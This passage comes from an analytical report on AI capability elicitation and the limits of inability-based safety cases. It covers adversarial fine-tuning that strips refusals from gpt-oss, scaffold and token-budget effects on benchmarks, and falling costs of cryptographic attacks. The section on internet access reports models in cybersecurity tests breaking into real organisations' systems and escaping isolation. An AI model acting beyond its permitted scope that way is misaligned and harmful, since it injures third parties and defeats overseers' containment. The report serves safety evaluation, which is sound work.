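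They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, whose parameters were secret. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The training raised many of the biology scores substantially, but the fine-tuned model still scored below o3 on every in-house biology benchmark except one, where it led by one point. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but on most benchmarks another open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss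 had reached before the extra training.

In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and extra computing power during the test, but none of these raised scores by more than four percentage points.

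Comparing the two fields shows that how much fine-tuning helps depends on what was limiting the model. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and from the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and browsing rarely helped. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, so specialist practice added little.

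OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. Testing the fine-tuned model supports that conclusion much better than testing the released model would have, because the released model's refusals would have been measured along with its ability. The result is still an estimate of the worst case, not an upper limit. Wallace and colleagues list several ways an attacker might do better, including larger and more varied training sets and more elaborate scaffolds.

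An attacker could also restore biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, though some evidence suggests this would not help much. OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology-related data, but the two models did about equally well on biology tests once both had stopped refusing.

The comparison with other open-weight models can support the claim that a release may add little danger, but it can't show that the model is incapable of causing harm, because a similar model that is already available could be dangerous too. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level even if no single release looked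 important. The threshold was not far off in biology, where OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### Whether attackers can do better than the developer

A developer can reply that its testers have more skill and better access than most attackers. The gpt-oss team, for instance, had the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Barnett and Thiergart partly accepted this argument, since they thought testers could probably outdo amateurs.

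The reply is strongest when the parameters are secret and the claim covers a short period. Outsiders then have to use the developer's service, where they usually cannot train the model freely and the developer can watch what they do. A few months also leave little time for anyone to invent better techniques, and the developer can restrict or withdraw the model if somebody does. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, keep monitoring any model they still control, and do elicitation testing before they release a model's parameters.

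With an open-weight model, most of these advantages disappear. The developer tests for a limited time with the techniques available at the time, while users can return to the same model whenever a new technique appears. Reference-grafting, for example, did not exist when OpenAI released gpt-oss, and it requires access to a model's internal activity.

The number of users also matters, because a developer's team may be better than almost every individual user and still miss a method that one of them finds. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a method. If 5,000 users try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The real chance would be lower if users copy each other's methods, since their attempts would not be independent, but copying also spreads one user's discovery to the rest. The same applies to a closed model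 with many users, although its developer can still respond.

Testers skilled in machine learning may also lack knowledge of the harmful task. The experiments with locked models suggest that good examples are often critical for eliciting a model's full ability, and a specialist in the field may have better examples than the developer.

A safety case therefore has to say which actors the testers tried to match and why their effort was sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether a company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match that of potential attackers.

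| Company | Score for justifying elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% |

Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% for acknowledging that tests should match realistic attackers and for listing some methods, even though they gave no quantities, such as the budget or time they would assume. The companies as a group did worse on a related criterion covering how they account for improvements to a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning. None scored above 50%, and seven scored 10% or less.

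Stelling and colleagues scored what the frameworks promised, not what the companies did, so a company with a score of zero may still test carefully, and a high score does not prove good elicitation. The scores are also partly out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. Still, without a stated standard, an outside reviewer cannot tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to elicit it. Frequent testing does not solve this problem, because a developer that repeats a weak test will keep underestimating its model. Naver scored 90% for promising to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance grew sixfold, but zero for justifying its elicitation.

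## Scaffolding and tools around the model

A language model on its own only turns one piece of text into another. To work through a long task, it needs software that gives it the task, carries out the actions it chooses and reports what happened. A test on such a task therefore measures the model together with its scaffold and tools, but inability claims are usually about the model alone. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim that leaves out these details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

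The omission matters because people use the same model in different ways. Developers sell their models inside their own scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for programming, and users build others. Someone who cannot afford to fine-tune a model, or has no access to its parameters, can still write a scaffold for it.

### What a scaffold adds

One of the simplest scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Others divide the work among several copies of the model. In Triframe, which METR (2026) uses in its own tests, one copy suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals before the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. A scaffold can also store notes, let the model run code, or summarise a record that has grown too long for the model to read.

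Scaffolding that lets a model check and repair its work helps most on long tasks, where small error rates add up. If a task has 40 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰). If a scaffold lets the model repair four mistakes out of five, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the same model completes the task about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰) without learning anything new. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the gain disappears if the model cannot recognise its mistakes or if the first mistake ends the attempt.

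Memory can matter more than checking. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the situation again at every step, so it may fail a task even though it can do each part on its own.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 unfamiliar computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so 50% does not mean that a model solved half the games. Models scored under 1% when the test launched. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

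GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company attributes much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.

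OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had a commercial interest in this result because both settings are features of a service it sells.

The foundation then ran its own comparison on GPT-6 Astra, the next major OpenAI model. The model scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to use OpenAI's memory features (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November 2026. That score also came from the adapted scaffold. With the standard scaffold, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC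 Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Games | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize's test | 70.3% | 100% |

More reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold and never fell below 96.7% with the adapted one. The adapted run was also cheaper at every level. The best standard score cost about $26,000, compared with $19,000 for the adapted scaffold's 99.9%. Testers who paid for more reasoning with the standard scaffold would have spent more and still missed much of the model's ability.

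GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% reflects both a better model and a different scaffold. With the standard scaffold, the score rose by about 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Changing the scaffold then added another 37. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right to attribute the 99.9% to the harness, another word for scaffold. Comparing the older model's 7.8% directly with the newer one's 99.9% wrongly credits the model with both gains.

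The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard setup by arguing that fair comparisons require the same conditions for every developer. This is a good reason to use the setup for ranking models. But an inability argument has to consider the best scaffold a real actor might use, and a deliberately minimal scaffold is a poor guide to what the model could do with that one. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It also examined GPT-6 Astra in a third setup where the model could run code. The model wrote its own planners and search programs for the games, and ARC Prize describes the results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools".

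Outsiders have reported even larger jumps. Soon after the launch, a scaffold built at Duke University raised Claude's score from 0.25% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, according to Particle News. One game is weak evidence because the builders can fit the scaffold to it. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own scaffold, compared with an official 30.16%. The company was testing its own software, possibly on different games from those behind the official score. Even so, scores were higher with a scaffold in all these results, and someone who had seen only the early official scores could easily have concluded that the models could not play.

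### The same model on other tasks

Researchers knew before ARC-AGI-3 that a finished model could be improved cheaply. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted what they called post-training enhancements into five types: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating data. To compare enhancements that help with different tasks, they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. An enhancement has a gain of five if it helps as much as training the model with five times the computing power. Some enhancements had gains of 5 to 20 at less than 1% of the training cost, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group.

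These figures are a problem for a developer who forecasts a model's capabilities during deployment from its training compute, one of the options Clymer and colleagues suggested. The forecast may be correct for the model as trained but too low for the same model a few months later.

In METR's 2024 study of post-training enhancements, OpenAI's own further training of GPT-4 raised its performance as an agent by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to PulseAugur's summary. METR then tried to improve the model further with different prompts and tools, but the gains were smaller and not statistically significant. The study suggested that outsiders may find it hard to make a model dramatically more dangerous once its developer has trained it competently.

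Later measurements show that the gain varies a great deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Starace's own experiment held the tasks fixed and changed only the scaffold and the model. It used GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three scaffolds:

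- ReAct, the simple loop.
- A scaffold with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing.
- A scaffold in which the model first writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out.

On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. The two structured scaffolds used fewer tools than ReAct but recovered more often from mistakes partway through, which is consistent with calculations of how repairing errors affects success.

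Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from structure on the harder questions. A developer therefore cannot assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. No single scaffold was best for all the models. Splitting the work among separate roles did better than ReAct for the Anthropic models on the harder questions, but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

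Some of the measured gaps may have other causes. ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with it mix the effects of the loop and the tools. Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model to save money. A model that reasons at length may do some of its own planning and checking, which could make the scaffold matter less.

### Where elaborate scaffolds added little

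METR's comparison from February 2026 is the best evidence against large scaffold effects. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sceptics had asked whether METR underestimated models by testing them in its own general-purpose scaffolds rather than in Claude Code or Codex, which companies had put so much work into. For example, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that those two products, not better models, caused much of the recent change in what AI could do in practice.

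METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found no statistically significant difference from the results with ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

The specialised scaffolds even caused some mistakes. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed its to-do list, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

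METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas its own tests run the model unsupervised. This limits what the result can show about misuse, because a criminal who supervises the model would be using it more like an ordinary Claude Code user than the way METR tested it. METR also thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better in Codex, though it doubted the time horizon would more than double. If a developer's model is already close to a threshold, even a doubling could take it past that threshold.

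A better model can also make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in the simpler ReAct loop. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did better without OpenAI's memory features than GPT-5.6 Sol did with them, although the two ran on different sets of games. In both cases, the newer model seems to do some of what the scaffold used to do.

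The difference between the large and small effects may come from what the weaker scaffold lacked. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard scaffold removed a memory that OpenAI had trained its models to use, so restoring it helped a great deal. In METR's test, ReAct and Triframe already gave the models what they needed, and further refinements made little difference. METR's 2024 study fits this pattern because OpenAI's training had already provided most of the available gain.

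A developer can strengthen an inability argument by testing the model in several competent scaffolds and showing that the scores have stopped rising. This is better evidence than a single score, but it applies only to the kind of task tested. A different kind of scaffold that nobody has tried could still greatly improve the results, as one did for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Internet access that testers thought was absent

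Scaffolds can also give a model tools that change what it can do. A safety case might claim that a model cannot harm anyone outside a test because it has no internet access. This inability claim applies only to that setting, and somebody has to check that the model has no internet access there.

In 2026, four Claude models were told during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were in fact connected to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September. In all four, an outside company had built the test, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's public models were switched off, as is normal in such tests. According to a passage quoted by Willison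 (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner was to blame.

Nobody noticed the mistake for about half a year. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If that is right, the models were already able to do harm, and only the missing isolation would have prevented it.

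The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions of the misconfigured test in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The average rate across many configurations can therefore be low even if one of them is dangerous.

In a test by OpenAI's partner Irregular, OpenAI models also had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

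Isolation can also fail after a test has begun. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different kind of mistake. It gave models internet access on purpose, as Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a capable human attacker would have access too, and that AISI wanted to measure what the models could really do. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, again with the developers' safeguards off. In 9 of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's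 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond the scope. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nine runs in 43 is about one in five, but this is not a general rate for Mythos 5. Some of the runs were connected, because later ones used material that an earlier one had left online. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear unsolvable within its scope, although the behaviour occurred in other runs too.

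AISI knew that the models had internet access but made a false assumption about what they would do with it. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and kept the same configuration as models became more capable. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

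Developers can check some of these premises directly. Before a test, they can confirm from inside the environment that it has no outside connection, and during the test they can run a monitor that raises an alarm if one appears. A statement in the prompt that the model has no outside access is not evidence that the statement is true.

### Claims that survive a change of configuration

Failure at the component steps of a task helps to show a margin of safety, and it is also the kind of failure most likely to persist when the model is given a new scaffold. A scaffold can order steps, repeat them and catch mistakes, but repeating a step helps little if the model never gets it right.

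Tools are harder to allow for because they can carry out a step for the model. Even the claim that GPT-2 cannot process audio is true only of the model alone, since a transcription program could turn speech into text that GPT-2 can read. Anyone who claims that a model lacks a skill therefore has to state which tools the testers provided and explain why other available tools would not make up for the missing skill.

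Some limits lie outside the software, so a better scaffold does not remove them. CSIS notes that a model may explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply the centrifuges. The claim that an actor cannot enrich uranium then depends on what the actor already owns.

Comparisons between models may hold up better than absolute scores. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the models stable. A developer could therefore be more confident that a new model is no more capable than one already in use, provided it tests both in the same scaffolds. The ranking can still change if only one of the models gets a better scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 in the Strands scaffold scored far above GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold.

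A safety case needs to restate other claims for each configuration, including those that rest on a score close to a threshold, on the model losing track of long tasks, or on a missing tool. METR wrote its conclusion about another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in roughly this form. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond earlier ones, with no "risk-critical changes to affordances" (what a model has the means to do). A safety case can similarly name the scaffold, tools, reasoning level and budget it covers, and list the changes that would require a new test.

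That is practical if the developer controls the whole product. If users can connect the model to their own software, the developer has to make a claim about every scaffold a realistic attacker could build, and that claim needs a wide margin.

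## Actors who accept high costs, and costs that fall

How much an attacker gets out of a model also depends on how much the attacker will spend. Assessors often say that an actor cannot do something when they mean only that it would cost too much. This could mean that the actor cannot afford it, which is still a claim about ability, or that the actor would not think the result worth the price, which depends on how badly the actor wants it. The main advantage of an inability argument is that it is supposed to hold without trusting anyone's intentions, and a developer who argues that an attack is not worthwhile loses that advantage.

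Assessors can mistake drawbacks other than expense for barriers. Aum Shinrikyo accepted repeated failure, Iraq accepted inefficiency, Hamas accepted exposure, and the 9/11 hijackers accepted personal loss. Time is another such drawback, since an attack that takes five months may suit a patient actor. An actor can also accept one drawback to avoid another, for instance by waiting months for a slow computer to finish what a richer actor would do in a day.

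### How cryptographers put a price on inability

Cryptographers estimate how much work the best known attack on an encryption system would take, and seldom claim that nobody can break it. They choose a system for which that work is more than any attacker could do. At a security level of n bits, an attacker needs about 2ⁿ steps, as many as it takes to try every key that is n binary digits long, so each extra bit doubles the work.

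A machine that tries a billion keys a second would need almost 600,000 years to try every 74-bit key, but a million such machines would finish in about seven months. The same million machines would need more than ten quadrillion years to try every 128-bit key. Trying every key is therefore possible at 74 bits for an actor who can pay for enough machines, but out of reach for anyone at 128 bits.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a long number into the two large primes that were multiplied to make it. Some factoring methods are much faster than trying every possibility, so RSA keys have to be longer than other keys to give the same protection. *New RSA number factored* puts the security level of an 862-bit RSA key at only 74 bits.

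These prices assume today's methods and machines. In 1977, RSA's inventors published a coded message that readers could decode only by factoring a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, and offered a $100 prize. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of roughly that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and fastest computers of the day. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after more than six months of work on some 1,600 machines. By then, mathematicians had found much better methods, computers were faster, and strangers could donate computer time over the internet. The inventors had recommended 200-digit numbers for real use, and the first number of that size on their company's challenge list was factored in 2005.

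### The records of 2026

RSA Security published its list of challenge numbers in 1991, according to Scientific American, and anyone can track how much computing factoring takes by following the records. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number using about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. In the comments on *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a reader judged that factoring a 1024-bit number would still cost many millions of dollars.

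The 2020 factoring record lasted more than six years, and then two new records followed within 16 days of each other. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's AI agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). The agents adapted existing software to run on GPUs, the chips that also run AI models, and used idle machines (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

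*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting them would cost almost $800,000, but a company with idle GPUs would pay little more than the cost of electricity. The market price therefore overstates the cost to anyone who already owns the machines or has stolen access to them.

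According to Ivezic, Weis thinks many organisations with data-centre GPUs could now break 1024-bit RSA keys. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes researchers who forged 1024-bit RSA signatures with 1,380 core-years of computing over five months, although the attack works only on a bare, rarely used form of signature. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the resources needed to forge 1024-bit signatures and to factor the keys (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026).

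Older cryptographic keys are now cheap to break. A 512-bit number that took a large team months to factor in 1999 took 700 GPU-hours in July 2026, according to Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, or about $2,100 at $3 per GPU-hour.

In these cases the price fell mainly because of better engineering. For HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, it fell because of a new attack. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, before anyone had put it into use.

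Halving a system's security level from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work needed for an attack by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The $100,000 was the cost of discovering the weakness, which has to be paid only once. Anyone who reads the result can then mount the attack with the reduced amount of work. An assessor who counts the research cost for every possible attacker will therefore overestimate what later attackers have to spend.

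### How larger budgets change test scores

Evaluations of AI models also have budgets, usually a limit on the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can read and write. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes, the testers record a failure, even if the model was making progress.

Extra tokens used to make little difference in cybersecurity tests, because models lost track of long tasks or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed for models released since November 2025. AISI and the testing company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more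 than $60.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustrative example, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 48% at 500 million tokens, or roughly $100 a run. The success rate must level off eventually, and a developer with a threshold of 40% would want to know whether it does so before or after reaching 40%.

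A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect of the token budget on time horizons, using an 80% success rate where METR uses 50%. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI, so the higher figure is partly an extrapolation. The larger budget also made progress appear faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

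A low token budget reduces performance most on the longest tasks. AISI's exercise "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand failures at 10 million tokens would therefore be evidence of inability only for actors who also stop at 10 million.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where larger token budgets stop improving results. They counted a curve as flat if, at the rate of improvement near the limit, a budget ten times larger would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, the oldest model seemed to have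 got stuck early, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps.

Outside cybersecurity, they compared the usual budget for each benchmark with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
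| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The small gains in software engineering partly reflect budgets that were already large. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the models differed widely. HealthBench is the clearest case of a real plateau, since every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

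Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where larger budgets added 15.5 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they did not. All the cybersecurity runs included this kind of feedback. A real attacker often gets it from the target by seeing whether the attack worked.

A developer can use a flat curve as evidence that a richer actor would do no better than the testers. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve may flatten because of the scaffold or the token allocation rather than because the model has reached its limit.

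### Testers' budgets and attackers' budgets

AISI's runs cost little compared with what a serious attacker could spend. The table shows how many $10 runs several budgets would buy. Aum and Iraq spent their money on weapons programmes rather than computing, but the sums show how much a criminal group and a state have been willing to pay.

| Budget | Amount | Number of $10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks | $3,550 | 355 |
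| The non-expert in the cyber safety case template | up to $1,000 | 100 |
| The work on HAWK | about $100,000 | 10,000 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's unconventional weapons | millions of dollars | hundreds of thousands |
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | $5–10 billion | 500 million to 1 billion |

Testers also have to divide their money among many tasks, while an attacker can spend everything on one. Even the non-expert with $1,000 could afford 100 attempts at a task that the testers tried five times.

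To make such budgets easier to compare, Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs $500 on average. A low success rate therefore makes success more expensive, but an actor with enough money can still pay for it.

When every run fails, the cost per success is unknown, but testers can calculate the lowest figure that their results allow. By the rule of three, n straight failures leave open a success rate of about 3/n. If each run costs c, the lowest cost per success they cannot rule out is about:

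c ÷ (3/n) = nc/3

A long run of failures can only support a claim that a success costs at least about a third of what the testers spent. A hundred failures at $10 each show, with 95% confidence, that a success costs at least about $340. Testers would have to spend about $3 million to support a price of $1 million from failures alone. AISI tasks usually get five attempts, and five failures at $10 each rule out only prices below about $22, which almost any actor could afford.

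This calculation covers only the cost of computing. An attacker may also need skilled people, equipment and a way to avoid arrest, which may cost far more than the runs. A developer can include these costs in the price if it has evidence for them, but should list them separately because cheaper computing will not reduce them.

### How an inability finding expires

A finding that was correct at the time of the test can become false even if the tested model does not change, because prices fall, better models appear, and similar models become available without restrictions.

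AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows how fast prices can fall. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a comparable open-weight model released four months later by the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. The price halved about every three months in the first comparison and slightly more than once a month in the second. These figures are based on advertised prices and tasks that were easy for the models, so the cost of harder tasks may change at a different rate.

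A developer can use such a rate to estimate how long a cost barrier will last. If a success costs $1 million and an actor has $1,000, the price has to halve about ten times before the actor can afford it. That takes two and a half years if prices halve every three months, but about nine months at the faster rate.

Better models can overturn a finding of inability more abruptly than larger budgets can. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer show the upper limit of the best models' ability. The 95-point margin that a developer might have thought very comfortable in July 2025 had lasted 14 months.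 Larger budgets probably explain only part of the rise, since a tenfold increase added about 12 points in McFadyen and colleagues' FrontierMath tests.

Open-weight models also remove the risk of exposure, because their developers cannot watch what users do. In October 2026, Barry estimated in Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability. AISI had put the lag for GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for general ability since January 2026.

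Other assessments disagree about how close the best open-weight models are. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived five months after its announcement. Epoch's estimated lag of six to seven months implies a lower level for GLM-5.3, which came out in August, because Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview that much earlier. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can carry out the same kind of attack as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the danger. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

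A developer can use the lag to estimate roughly how long its own restrictions can keep an ability scarce. The lag does not affect the claim that one particular model lacks the ability. But a safety case's claim that criminals cannot do something with AI stops being true as soon as they can obtain any model that is good enough.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 of computing each. That is the non-expert's whole budget in the cyber template. The researchers knew how to set up the work, so a novice with the same budget might still fail, but not for lack of money.

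### Safety margins and retesting

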